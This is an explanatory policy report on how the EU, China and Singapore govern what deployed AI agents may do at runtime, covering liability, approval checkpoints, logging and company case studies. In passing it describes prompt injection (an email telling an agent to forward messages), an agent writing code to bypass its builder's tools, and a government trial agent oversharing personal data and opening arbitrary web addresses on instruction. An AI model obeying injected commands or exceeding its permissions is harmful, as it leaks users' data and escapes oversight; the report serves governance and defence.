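# How National Regimes Regulate the Runtime Autonomy of Deployed AI Agents

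## What does it mean to regulate an AI agent while it is running?

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal by planning steps and acting through tools such as email, payments or code. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent told to "book the trip" searches, compares options, fills in forms and pays. It decides many of these steps itself, long after its developer released it and often while the user is doing something else. Runtime autonomy refers to what a running agent may decide and do without a person making the decision.

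Lawmakers can attach legal duties to the release of an agent's underlying model, to the finished product, to the organisation that deploys the agent, or to a single act such as a payment. Governments have made different choices, without an agreed definition of "AI agent". The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* acknowledges that the term has no legal meaning in the EU and that people use it for different kinds of artefact. The Commission still considers agents covered by the EU AI Act, through the Act's definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do a wide range of tasks).

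### From goal to next step

An AI agent works in a loop. A person sets a goal, and the model drafts a plan. The model then issues a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and the values to put into it (such as an amount, an address or a search term). Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result. The model reads the result together with what came before and picks the next step. The agent continues this way until it finishes or stops to ask a question.

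Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post from the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of an employee who asks Claude to file the receipts from a business trip. Claude plans to transcribe each photo, extract the amount and the vendor, categorise the expense and submit it through the employer's system. The system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude does not know the cap, so it asks whether it may fetch the expense policy from the shared drive, reads it, changes the plan and continues. Claude added this step in response to the flagged bill, and nobody had to write it into the product beforehand.

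Training determines some of an agent's behaviour, and the builder determines more by writing the harness, the instructions and guardrails around the model. The rest depends on the conditions of each run. Permissions determine which files, accounts and services the agent can access, so the same agent poses different risks on a company laptop than on a private phone. Instructions may require it to follow a set procedure or let it use its own judgement. Memory can carry information, including sensitive information, from one session into the next. The agent's behaviour also depends on the material it encounters, which may be hostile. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides commands in material the agent will read, such as an email telling it to forward the last ten messages to a stranger, and a vulnerable model may obey.

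Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy, two ideas that people often conflate. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) defines action-space as the range of things an agent's tools and permissions let it do, and autonomy as how far the agent may decide for itself how to reach its goal. A coding agent that may search and read any file but change none has a good deal of autonomy and a small action-space. Schemes that sort agents into levels by autonomy alone don't account for action-space.

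A regulator could not check all of an agent's behaviour before release, according to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026). The same agent with the same task may take different steps on different runs, so there is no single behaviour to verify. Kaptein et al. have seen runs of a handful of steps and runs of thousands. Some agents can also write code, and an agent that writes its own function for sending email bypasses the email tool its builder controls. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and it acknowledges that most agents now at work in companies do not have unconstrained code execution.

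*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) concludes from the same facts that governing agents is a runtime problem. It treats alignment, roughly whether a model has the aims its makers intended, as a property of the model and authority as a property of the deployment, so even a perfectly aligned agent needs limits on what it may access. The need for limits seems right, but calling governance a runtime problem goes a little far, because people can set most limits on authority in advance. An agent with no permission to send email cannot send any, whatever the model outputs. IMDA recommends building such limits into the tools instead of asking for good behaviour in a prompt, and it observes that most agents in companies mix fixed rules with some autonomy. That leaves the agent's choices within the limits to be governed at runtime. A refund bot may have very few such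 choices, but for an assistant with a payment card and a vague goal, they are most of what matters.

### Four parties, or one

Four roles recur in the official documents, under varying names. The model provider develops and releases the underlying model. The system provider builds the agent product and puts it on the market. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work under its own authority, and the user gives the agent tasks.

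The expenses agent can involve four separate parties. One company trains the model, a software firm builds the expenses product on top of it, an employer buys the product and connects it to its accounts, and an employee hands over the receipts. But if Anthropic's own staff filed their receipts with Anthropic's own agent, the company would be model provider, system provider and deployer, and the user would be one of its employees. Consumer products often fall in between. OpenAI, for example, makes the models and also runs ChatGPT on them (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*). Real supply chains can include more than four parties, and IMDA also lists platform providers and the firms that supply tools.

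When an agent runs on another company's model, the EU AI Act regulates the model and the system separately, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026). The model provider, the system provider and the deployer each have their own duties, and a firm that fills several roles has the duties of each. Where different firms fill these roles, each can shift responsibility to another. Four British regulators that work together as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum call this the "many hands problem" in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026). They suggest that model providers build the means for monitoring, logging and emergency shutdown, system providers adapt them to the particular risks, and deployers run the oversight and reporting.

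California's AB 316, as Curl and Rozenshtein describe it, stops a defendant from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. A court must still decide which of the human parties should pay.

### Where a duty can attach

Curl and Rozenshtein map the AI supply chain from chip makers to end users and find a trade-off in where rules apply. Rules near the top are blunter because those applying them know little about how people will use the technology. Rules can be more precise near the bottom, but someone has to monitor particular uses, which is hard at scale and often falls to firms with few resources or little incentive to do it. For agents, this trade-off applies across four points where rules can attach.

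Model release is a good point at which to impose duties to test, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. There are few model providers, so a regulator can keep track of them, and finding a flaw in a model reveals a flaw in many of the products that use it. Under California's SB 53, for example, the state attorney general can sue developers for up to $1 million if they fail to report safety incidents or follow their own safety frameworks. Rules at this point can also take agents into account. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive when it designates the model as one with "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. But a model provider does not know which accounts other people will later connect to the model, and tests of one model will not reveal harm that arises only when agents interact and no single output is harmful. *The EU AI Act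 is Not Ready for Agents*, by Gardhouse and Oueslati, says that the EU's code of practice for model providers acknowledges such risks but gives no guidance on what mitigating them requires.

A duty on the product can require features such as logs, a way for people to intervene, and documented risk management. Much of the EU AI Act takes this form. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, a summary from an industry foundation, notes that Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. The high-risk rules start to apply only in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Product duties depend on the purpose the builder declares. In the EU, an agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, while one that answers customers' questions mostly has to meet transparency rules. Yet Nannini and colleagues observe that the great majority of agents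 share the same basic design, and they conclude that an agent's legal profile depends on the field it works in, what it does to outside systems and whose rights it affects. A builder can state those things for a recruitment tool, but largely has to guess for an open-ended agent, which has a broad goal and no advance list of actions.

The deployer knows more about how an agent is used because it chose the task, granted the permissions and can see the accounts. Duties to restrict access, train staff, keep records and name someone responsible therefore naturally fall on it. Article 26 of the EU AI Act, for example, generally requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. But a deployer may not know how a purchased agent works or that an unregistered one is running. IMDA warns that organisations may find it hard to learn what a vendor's agent infers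 from conversations or how it stores data. *Five Primitives* points out that companies discover agents more often than they set them up, and that controls covering only known agents govern only the compliant ones. In a private household, there may be no deploying organisation between the seller and the user to bear these duties.

The remaining level is the individual action, which some laws already regulate without mentioning agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Smith's shorter guide to the paper he co-wrote, gives the example of Article 5 of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, on the confidentiality of communications. Article 5 applies whenever an agent reads emails, messages or browser data, regardless of who released the model or what the builder said the product was for.

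Some researchers would put most of the control at the point where the agent acts. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes leaving the agent's reasoning alone and intervening only when it is about to do something irreversible. The agent would first have to produce evidence from an independent authority, for example that a drug interaction has been checked, a software build has passed its tests or a licence is valid. This approach is attractive because it requires only a list of the acts that need such evidence, not a prediction of the agent's path.

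Checking each action separately can miss a breach that arises only from a combination of actions. In an example from Kaptein and colleagues, reading a database and sending an email are each harmless, but reading confidential records and then emailing an outsider may be a leak. A person who approves the email will not notice the problem unless somebody shows them what the agent did earlier. A breach is harder to detect when it involves several agents. For example, a bank keeps its advisory and trading sides apart, and an agent on one side hands a task to an agent on the other. Each agent stays within its permissions, but the combined result breaches the barrier. Kaptein and colleagues therefore propose that software outside the agent estimate the probability of a violation before each step, based on which agent is acting, everything it has done so far, what it proposes to do next and the state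 of the wider organisation. A legal duty to do this would require records that can be linked across agents, and sometimes across companies, which is much more demanding than a rule about payments.

### What kind of rule it is

Documents about agents use "must" and "should" loosely, so readers have to trace each apparent duty to its source. Binding law, such as the EU AI Act, SB 53 and data protection law, creates duties that a court or regulator can enforce. Guidance is official text that recommends or interprets but creates no new duty by itself. IMDA's framework, a "living document" of best practices, is guidance. The DRCF paper is weaker still, because the regulators state on its second page that nobody should take it as an indication of current or future policy. One of its summary points calls for clear thresholds for when an agent "must seek human approval", but this is not a British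 requirement. The paper also describes a real duty under data protection law, which requires human involvement in some automated decisions with serious effects on a person.

Technical standards describe how to meet a requirement in enough detail for an engineer to follow. Under the EU AI Act, following a harmonised standard (one written at the Commission's request) is voluntary, but a firm that does so is presumed to comply. Nannini and colleagues reported in April 2026 that most of these standards were still confidential working drafts, due to be finished in the last quarter of the year. The Act already fixes the requirements themselves. Other standards have no such tie to law, including the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic created to connect models with tools and data.

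Industry pledges are voluntary promises by companies. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) is one, and its principles include keeping humans in control and protecting privacy. A company can usually revise such a document whenever it likes. Pledges are not entirely separate from law, though, since SB 53 lets the state sue a developer for breaking its own safety framework.

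### A household agent told to cut costs

Suppose a woman tells her personal AI agent to cut the household's costs and gives it access to her email, a payment card and her shopping accounts. In one day the agent reads her bills, cancels a subscription, accepts a new broadband contract, pays a fee and passes some of her personal data to a seller's AI agent. She chose the goal but none of these five acts, and she may learn of them only from the confirmation emails.

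The DRCF gives "sort my bills" as an example of what people will ask agents to do. It describes a very similar shopping or switching agent that collects personal data, compares products, accepts terms, starts a payment and shares data with third parties. The regulators call it "bundling" when steps that used to be separate decisions for the customer run together, sometimes in parallel. They ask whether the customer understood what she was delegating, and when the agent should have checked back with her.

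The five acts also differ in their effects and in how easily she can undo them. Reading a bill changes nothing outside her inbox. She may be able to restart the subscription, possibly at a worse price. The broadband contract binds her to a company she has not dealt with, the fee has left her account, and she cannot make the seller's agent delete the information it received. The order of the acts matters too, because the information her agent could pass on in the evening depended on which bills it had opened that morning.

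## What does China require of agents in operation?

On 8 May 2026, three Chinese agencies published a policy on which decisions a running agent may make alone and which it must leave to the person it works for. The agencies were the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet; the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy; and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Few governments have addressed so directly what an agent may do while it runs. But the policy, *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents* (the Opinions), is mostly a work programme for officials and does not yet bind companies. China's binding rules for agents come from older laws and one recent notice about phones and similar devices.

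### An agent as a product

The Opinions define agents as "intelligent systems with autonomous capabilities for perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", in the translation by Sinocism, a newsletter on China. The agencies call agents an important form of AI product and service, so they treat them as things people build and sell rather than as models. The definition sets no minimum level of autonomy and leaves unclear whether a system without memory counts. It also extends beyond software, since later points cover robots that clean, move stock in warehouses or work at disaster sites. This vagueness does little harm while no duty depends on the definition. If a filing rule used the same definition, a booking bot that remembers its customers might have to register.

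Half of the 38 points describe uses that the government wants to promote, from diagnosing pests on farms to evaluating tenders. The State Council's wider "AI+" programme aims to push adoption of agents and new smart devices past 70% by 2027. The safeguards are mainly in points 5 to 14. In *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), translated by Sinocism, a CAC official names privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control as risks, and attributes them to agents' high autonomy and high permissions. IMDA distinguishes much the same two factors as autonomy and action-space.

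### Three classes of decision

Point 6 sorts decisions into those only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. The agencies want clear "boundaries and required permissions" for each class, according to the full translation that accompanies Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. They also want users to keep the right to know what an agent does autonomously and the final say over those actions. Agents are meant to stay within what the user has authorised.

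The classes apply to individual decisions, so the scheme is finer than one that assigns the whole product a single autonomy tier. One assistant may take decisions of all three kinds within a minute. However, the agencies did not assign any decisions to the classes or name anyone to do so. Geopolitechs asks whether an agent may place orders, make payments, delete files, email customers or approve loans, and point 6 answers none of these questions. Reading the bills looks like a decision the household agent could take alone. Most people would probably want to decide on the broadband contract themselves, or at least authorise it, but the text gives no basis for classifying it that way.

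It is also unclear how specific an authorisation has to be. If a general instruction such as "cut the household's costs" authorises everything that follows, the middle class adds very little. If each payment needs separate authorisation, the agent has an approval checkpoint, a point at which it must stop until a person agrees to the next action. The wording of point 6 is compatible with both readings, so calling it a human-approval requirement would overstate it.

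The user's final say is hardest to interpret when an agent decides alone. A user can exercise it before an action, by interrupting the action, or by reversing the result. Reversal may work for a cancelled subscription, but not for personal data that a seller's agent already holds. If an act is irreversible, the user has to exercise the final say beforehand, and then the agent is no longer deciding alone. The most workable reading is probably that an agent may decide alone only what the user can still stop or undo, though the agencies did not say so.

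The rights in point 6 also belong only to the user, so a job applicant whom an employer's agent rejects does not have them. The Opinions do not specify whether the user in a company is the employee who types the instruction or the employer who deployed the agent, so it is unclear which of them holds the rights.

### Records, blocking and sensitive sectors

In point 7, the agencies call for embedded rules and guardrails to keep agents within the law. They also want to "explore" blockchain and related technologies for verifiable, traceable records of agent behaviour in key application scenarios. A blockchain makes records hard to alter, but it doesn't capture actions that the agent never logged. The Opinions don't specify which events to log, how long to keep the records or who must keep them.

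Point 10 is the closest to a monitoring rule. The agencies ask for routine risk identification, early warning and intervention, and for people and machines to work together to review, intercept and block. They mostly list harms that agents do to outsiders: automated attacks, privacy violations, false information and fraud. Point 10 is therefore less relevant to an agent that quietly exceeds its own user's wishes. Point 2, in the part about industrial foundations, also includes tools to detect non-compliant behaviour, intervene in it, block it and recover from it. Recovery is useful because blocking cannot reverse a bad payment that has already gone through, but in point 2 it is only a research goal.

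Point 11 ties the strength of control to the field of use and the potential impact. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and other relevant regulators are to decide which uses to allow, and to apply filing (registration with the authority), testing and product recall. For lower-risk fields such as daily entertainment and office work, the agencies rely on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. They do not list the sensitive sectors, but Point 3 supports mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, which may be among them.

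This approach suits an agent with one job, such as a diagnosis assistant, but an open-ended agent may change fields several times a day. An office assistant belongs in the lighter group while it drafts memos. It may still belong there when it pays invoices or sorts staff medical certificates, but the Opinions have no rule for agents that move between groups. The meaning of recall is also less clear for an agent on the provider's servers than for a physical product such as a car. It presumably means switching off a version.

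### Did the Opinions take effect on 15 July?

The Opinions have no commencement date and no penalties, so accounts that say they became enforceable on 15 July 2026 are wrong. The English summary from Xinhua, the state news agency, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), calls the document "guidelines". Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, only laws, regulations and formal government rules can create penalties, and a policy opinion is none of these. Under point 11, regulators are to apply filing, testing and recall in accordance with existing laws, rules and standards, so they need a legal basis outside the Opinions.

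The interim measures on human-like interactive services, which took effect on 15 July, are binding and separate from the Opinions. They cover products such as AI companions. The two documents are easy to confuse because in point 5 of the Opinions the agencies warn of addiction and emotional dependence among minors and the elderly, which is also a concern with companions. The measures may apply to an agent that doubles as a companion, but they do not cover one that only files receipts.

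China's new five-year plan for digital development also lists agents and human-like interactive services separately and calls on officials to improve assessment and filing for both, as the legal scholar Zhao Jingwu notes in Legal Daily's *Allocating Cybersecurity Duties Sensibly in Agent Applications* (2026). His commentary appeared on 4 December, almost seven months after the Opinions, so a filing system for agents was still at least partly unfinished. Companies nevertheless have good reason to prepare for rules that three powerful agencies have announced, and the CAC official promised in the official answers that supporting policies would follow.

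### The law that binds today

China has no dedicated AI law, as the Supreme People's Court acknowledged when it announced its *Opinions on Hearing AI-Related Disputes* (2026). The State Council's 2026 legislative plan called for faster work on AI legislation, according to *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a policy note on the Opinions. For now, agents fall under laws written for other purposes.

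The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in China. Providers whose services can sway public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. After release, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it and correct the model, and must act against users who use the service to break the law. An agent that talks to the public falls under these rules. But the Measures deal with content, so they do not cover payments an agent makes.

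The Measures also exempt organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public, which excludes much of the agent use inside companies. That use is growing fast. *Agents Land Faster as "Digital Employees" Enter Every Industry* (Zhou, Wang and Li, 2026) cites survey data in which 40.3% of Chinese companies had adopted agents by the first half of 2026, up from 17.3% at the end of 2024.

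The amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, has a new article on AI that commits the state to support research, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring. The article gives companies no new duty specific to agents, so the law's older duties matter more here. Network operators, which include most firms that run online services, must guard against intrusions, prepare for incidents and keep network logs for at least six months. But a network log may show only that an agent connected to a broadband seller at 14:02, and not which instruction it was following or why it chose that seller. The amendment also raised the law's fines, to as much as 10 million yuan in the most serious cases.

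The Personal Information Protection Law comes close to regulating individual actions. A company that passes personal data to another company must inform the person and obtain separate consent. If the company behind the household agent counts as handling the woman's data, her general consent at the start would not cover sending it to the seller's agent. If she counts as handling the data herself, the law's exemption for household affairs may apply instead.

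### Guidelines and standards

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, offers deployers more practical advice. On 1 July 2026 it issued security guidelines for organisations that deploy or use agents built on large models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*, an entry in a regulation tracker. The guidelines belong to TC260's series of practice guides, which are not binding, although the tracker lists them under "cybersecurity regulation". TC260 opened its consultation on 31 March, more than five weeks before the Opinions appeared, so the guidelines were not simply derived from the Opinions.

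In August, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner (2026) drew up a checklist with reference to the TC260 guidelines that gives some idea of the steps involved. The commissioner advises organisations to define why the agent needs personal data, choose a product with built-in safeguards, obtain the installation file from an official source and check that nobody has tampered with it. These steps all come before the agent first acts. Hong Kong has its own legal system, and the checklist is general advice.

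TC260 has also drafted a practice guide on security when agents interact. It consulted on the draft from 29 July to 12 August, and Digital Policy Alert lists no final version. A practice guide creates no requirements, even though this one has the word "requirements" in its title.

Work on identity is further along. In June the market regulator approved national standards on how agents connect, partly to counter impersonation and data leaks, as reported in 21st Century Business Herald's *MIIT Advances Standards on AI Privacy Protection* (2026). Zhou and colleagues count seven such standards. Shared identities would not determine what each agent may do, but they would help with monitoring, because an investigator can link the records of two companies' agents only if both companies recognise the same identifiers.

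A mandatory standard could matter more than any of these. In July the national standards body approved the drafting of *Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications*, which will cover agents offered to the public. It responds to risks including leaked information, runaway permissions, misuse of tools and departures from the user's intent, according to Yi (2026), in *World's First Mandatory National Standard for Agent Security Formally Launched*. The drafters, led by China Mobile and two other bodies, are supposed to turn broad policy limits into requirements that a laboratory can test. For point 6, they would finally have to decide which actions need authorisation. Chinese law forbids the sale of products that fail a mandatory standard, but this one has only been approved for drafting and is not yet binding.

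### Phones with a built-in agent

China's firmest agent-specific rules so far concern devices. Phones already need a network-access licence there, so MIIT could add conditions for agents without a new law. It did so on 6 November 2026, in a notice on phones, tablets, wearables and similar devices with a preinstalled agent.

During network-access testing, the manufacturer must now verify that the agent and device work together, and the device must undergo a fraud-risk assessment, according to National Business Daily's *MIIT Strengthens Network-Access Management of Agent Devices* (2026). The device must stay consistent with the licensed version. If it changes significantly, the manufacturer must report to the ministry and test again as required. The wording on identity is softer, stating that agents "should refer to" the interconnection standards for a unique code. Developers must also list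 compatible device models in the product's settings, according to Eastmoney's *New Access Rules for Agent Devices Arrive* (2026).

Parts of the notice apply after a device is sold. According to Zhou (2026), a Xinhua report on the notice, a manufacturer that updates devices over the air must prepare an upgrade plan, have experts assess it and seek comments before users receive the update. The ministry also wants app developers to declare whether agents may operate their apps. Zhou and colleagues describe a Nubia phone whose user says only that he is going home at six and needs a car. The phone's assistant works out the destination, calls up a ride-hailing service and picks the car and the route. A ride-hailing company that declared its app off limits to agents would reduce what the assistant can do, possibly more to protect its own business than the passenger.

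Still, the notice regulates versions of a product, not its individual acts. Neither National Business Daily nor Zhou's Xinhua report describes a requirement that the assistant ask before it orders the car. The notice may also miss important changes, because much of a phone agent's behaviour can come from a model on a remote server, which the developer can replace without changing anything on the phone. Whether the notice covers such a replacement depends largely on whether the ministry treats it as a significant change.

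### What companies have promised

Chinese companies have promised more about running agents than the law requires. On 4 November 2026, twenty organisations released a self-discipline pact with eight measures. Kuaikeji's *Twenty Leading Chinese Organisations Join Forces* (2026) lists Tencent, Alibaba, Huawei and CAICT, a state research institute, among them, and links the pact to the Opinions' call for industry self-regulation. Cui's *Secure Interconnection of Agents Now Has a Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) reports that the signatories commit to risk assessment, monitoring of running agents, control of their behaviour and an automatic cut-off when something abnormal happens. They also agree to supervision by industry bodies and the public. Neither account mentions a penalty, and the cut-off's effectiveness depends on the definition of "abnormal", which each company can apparently write for itself.

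Another pact, on agents and personal information, dates from July and had 31 initial signatories, according to Leiphone's *Self-Discipline Pact on Agents and Personal Information Released* (2026).

The clearest human-approval rule comes from an industry guide that Xinhua's website and CAICT published with others in June. The guide sets five security levels for assistant agents and calls for human review of high-risk operations. In financial services, a person must review every operation that moves money, according to *Security Grading Guide for Assistant Agents Released* (Cao and Xiang, 2026). This requirement is far more definite than point 6, but it is not law. The guide's compilers also have a commercial interest, since they recommend Xinhua's own content as a trustworthy knowledge base for assistants.

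### Does autonomy raise the duty of care?

When an agent causes harm, Chinese courts generally hold a defendant liable only if the defendant was at fault. Article 3 of the Supreme People's Court's 24-article opinion on AI disputes, published on 7 September 2026, sets out this rule, with exceptions where a statute expressly imposes liability without fault or presumes fault. According to the legal scholar Sun Haoliang in *Translating the Rules* (Legal Daily, 2026), judges assess fault by weighing the setting, the degree of autonomy, the transparency of the technology, the potential risk and its reach, and whether prevention was technically possible.

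So autonomy matters, but Article 3, as Sun presents it, does not specify whether more autonomy means a higher duty of care. A court could reason that a provider who builds an agent to act unsupervised must take more care over it. The provider could reply that it could not have foreseen the particular act. The court's reasoning seems stronger, because a provider can foresee what kind of thing might go wrong even when it can't foresee the specific act. But autonomy could also count against the user, who handed over a payment card with a vague instruction.

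It is also unclear which liability rules apply to an agent. The court places physical AI products, such as self-driving cars, under product liability, which makes producers liable for defects without proof of fault. For generative AI that damages someone's reputation or privacy, the court borrows the notice rule from internet law, under which the provider is liable if it fails to act promptly after the victim complains, as People's Court Daily's *Putting People First* (2026) explains. An agent that signs a bad contract fits neither rule well, because it has no physical form and the money is gone by the time anyone complains. Judges would presumably fall back on Article 3.

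The opinion guides judges in applying existing statutes. A member of the court's adjudication committee calls it a "normative document" in People's Court Daily's *Technology Is No "Exemption Card"* (2026), and it is not a formal judicial interpretation, which Chinese judges can cite as law. In copyright cases, the court wants each party's liability to match its ability to control the system and its duty of care, as Judge Li Jian told Liu (2026) in *Supreme People's Court Issues First Judicial Rules on AI*. Judges could sensibly apply that principle to agents, since the model provider, the system provider and the deployer control different parts of a run.

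### Where the duties attach

| Point of attachment | In force now | Guidance, or work for regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Security assessment and algorithm filing for public generative AI services that can sway opinion | Better assessment and filing, under the five-year plan |
| Product | Network-access tests, fraud assessment and change reports for devices with built-in agents | Mandatory security standard, still in drafting; filing, testing and recall in sensitive sectors |
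| Deployment | Network logs, incident plans, data protection | TC260's deployment guidelines |
| Action | Separate consent before a company passes on personal data; liability for fault | The three decision classes, traceable records, interception and blocking |

The filing duty in the first row formally falls on the service provider, although the authorities look closely at the model behind the service.

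Points 6, 7, 10 and 11 of the Opinions are still instructions to regulators or hopes for what industry will build. If the household agent ran in China, its provider might need the woman's separate consent to share her data and could face a fault-based claim if the agent harmed her. No agent-specific rule in force would require the provider to make the agent stop and ask before accepting the broadband contract.

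## What does Singapore ask of organisations that deploy agents?

Singapore's main document on agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, gives much more specific guidance on running an agent than China's Opinions, but no organisation has to follow it. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, launched the framework in Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry's launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), presents it as guidance that recommends measures. IMDA, which wrote the framework, published version 1.5 on 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June.

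The advice is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Its four parts cover limits set beforehand, human accountability, technical controls and users' responsibilities.

### Choosing the task and setting limits

An organisation should first ask whether a task suits an agent, since ordinary software with fixed steps does some jobs better. IMDA treats risk as a combination of impact (how bad a failure would be) and likelihood, and lists some of the factors that affect each.

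| Factor | Affects | Lower-risk example | Higher-risk example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for error in the field | Impact | Summarising internal meetings | Carrying out financial transactions |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Public information only | Customers' personal data, especially with lasting memory |
| Access to external systems | Impact | Internal or isolated tools | Sending data to other companies |
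| Scope of actions | Impact | Reading a database | Changing it, or operating a whole computer |
| Reversibility | Impact | Scheduling a meeting | Emailing outsiders |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Following a set procedure | Choosing every step |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Listing action points from a transcript | Applying a nuanced data-sharing policy |
| Exposure to external systems | Likelihood | A knowledge base that trusted staff maintain | The open web |
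| Outside provider | Likelihood | An agent built in-house | A vendor's agent that the organisation cannot see into |
| System complexity | Likelihood | One agent working in sequence | Several agents deciding together |

External systems count towards both the impact and the likelihood of harm, because an agent connected to them can do damage there and can also pick up hostile instructions. Autonomy counts only towards likelihood, so a highly autonomous agent with a small action-space may still pose little risk.

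IMDA does not weight the factors or set a score above which an organisation should involve a person or drop the project. The household agent from the first section would be high-risk on nearly any reading, since it handles personal data, deals with outsiders and spends money. IMDA even gives entering into a contract as an example of a hard-to-reverse act, because it creates further obligations. But the company behind that agent cannot tell from the factors which powers to withhold.

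Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, used similar factors to sort its internal IT requests into tiers for an agent. It scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent finds the probable cause and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it first. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which include security changes and new software releases.

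Dayos can do this because its requests, unlike an open-ended agent's tasks, come in familiar types. Even so, its tiers overlap in places. The company puts access requests in the lowest tier, reasoning that every action there is reversible, and permission changes in the highest, although granting someone access usually means changing a permission. An engineer who withdraws access two weeks later also cannot recover data that somebody copied in the meantime.

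After choosing a task for an agent, the organisation should give it only the tools and data the task requires, write procedures for it to follow, and prepare a way to take it offline. Where a limit works only if the model follows instructions, IMDA recommends more monitoring or human review. Some risk will remain, and the organisation decides for itself whether that risk is tolerable.

### Who the agent is and whose authority it has

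Logs are of little use unless they show which agent acted and for whom. IMDA recommends that each agent have a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically, and that one central system issue and track all identities and permissions. The organisation should record whether the agent acted independently or for a particular user, and tie its identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. An agent cannot be held accountable, so any chain of supervising agents needs to end with a person or a department.

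Permissions should be narrow, expire after a set time or at the end of a session, and not pass from one agent to another. As a rule of thumb, users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. This stops employees from using an agent to read files they are not allowed to see, but it does not stop the agent from misusing access they legitimately have.

IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems are poorly suited to agents. Most are designed for one individual with fixed permissions, whereas an agent may work for several people with different permissions or create sub-agents. IMDA therefore offers these practices as interim advice while the industry develops standards.

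### When the agent should stop for approval

The second part of the framework starts with dividing responsibility among senior management, product teams, security teams and users, and settling obligations with vendors by contract. IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously oversee every agent at scale. It recommends approval checkpoints for four kinds of action:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing something that may create liability
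- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's work or choosing a delivery route twice the median length
- actions that users have chosen to approve themselves, such as purchases above a certain amount

These examples clearly improve on the Chinese agencies' approach, which created classes of decision without assigning any decisions to them. A provider that followed the examples would make the household agent stop before accepting the broadband contract and before paying the fee. The agent would probably also stop before sending personal data to the seller's agent.

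IMDA's examples are not fully consistent. The list of irreversible actions includes payments with no minimum amount, but elsewhere IMDA accepts an arrangement in which a person approves only critical steps, such as payments above a preset sum. "Sending communications" is also unqualified, and a customer-service agent that waited for approval of every message would save very little work. An auditor could not apply the list as it stands, so it is best used as a starting point for an organisation's own policy.

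IMDA also says that approval requests should be short and make the risk clear, and that the approver needs enough expertise to judge the action. Letting the approver edit a complicated plan may be more useful than asking for a yes or no. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require a written reason.

Approvers tire of alerts and come to trust a system that has usually been right, so version 1.5 suggests tracking how often they reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. Few rejections may mean that approvers are rubber-stamping or that the agent performs well, so an organisation would have to check a sample of the approved actions to know which.

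The agent should not proceed if no approver is available or no policy covers a new kind of action. This default is sound for a narrow agent, but an open-ended agent keeps encountering new kinds of action and might stop constantly.

Tencent's case study shows how one company sets its checkpoints. CodeBuddy, a coding agent that Tencent's engineers use, may read files without approval. It needs approval to modify files, and that approval lasts for one session. It also needs approval to run shell commands, which are direct instructions to the operating system, and that approval is permanent for the project or command. Network requests need approval too, and separate rules determine which external tools the agent may use freely, may use only with approval or may not use.

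Users and organisations can loosen these defaults for a low-risk project, such as an internal documentation site. CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain language, including any side effects. If a command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, for instance because it would also write an unexpected file, the system can require new approval.

Permanent approval is probably the weakest of these settings, because it relies on automated detection to catch familiar commands that have become dangerous. Letting CodeBuddy read without approval is also riskier than it seems, because an approved network request could leak passwords it has already read. The case study has no figures on how often engineers refuse an action or how often the detection misses a dangerous one.

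### Testing, rollout and stopping

IMDA recommends that organisations test an agent before deployment to check whether it completes its task, follows its procedures, seeks approval when it should and uses the right tools in the right order. It also recommends running each test several times and testing agents together as well as separately.

A trial by Google and three Singapore government agencies shows why organisations should also check more than an agent's final result. The trial used agents that operate a computer through its screen. One task was helping citizens apply for social assistance, and in a significant number of cases the agent included personal details that the application did not need. The agent's logged reasoning sometimes described these details as relevant, or included the assumption that it had to pass on everything it had. This helped the testers see what to correct,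 although IMDA warns elsewhere that a model's stated reasoning may not accurately explain its actions. In another part of the trial, the agent sometimes opened arbitrary web addresses when instructed to do so.

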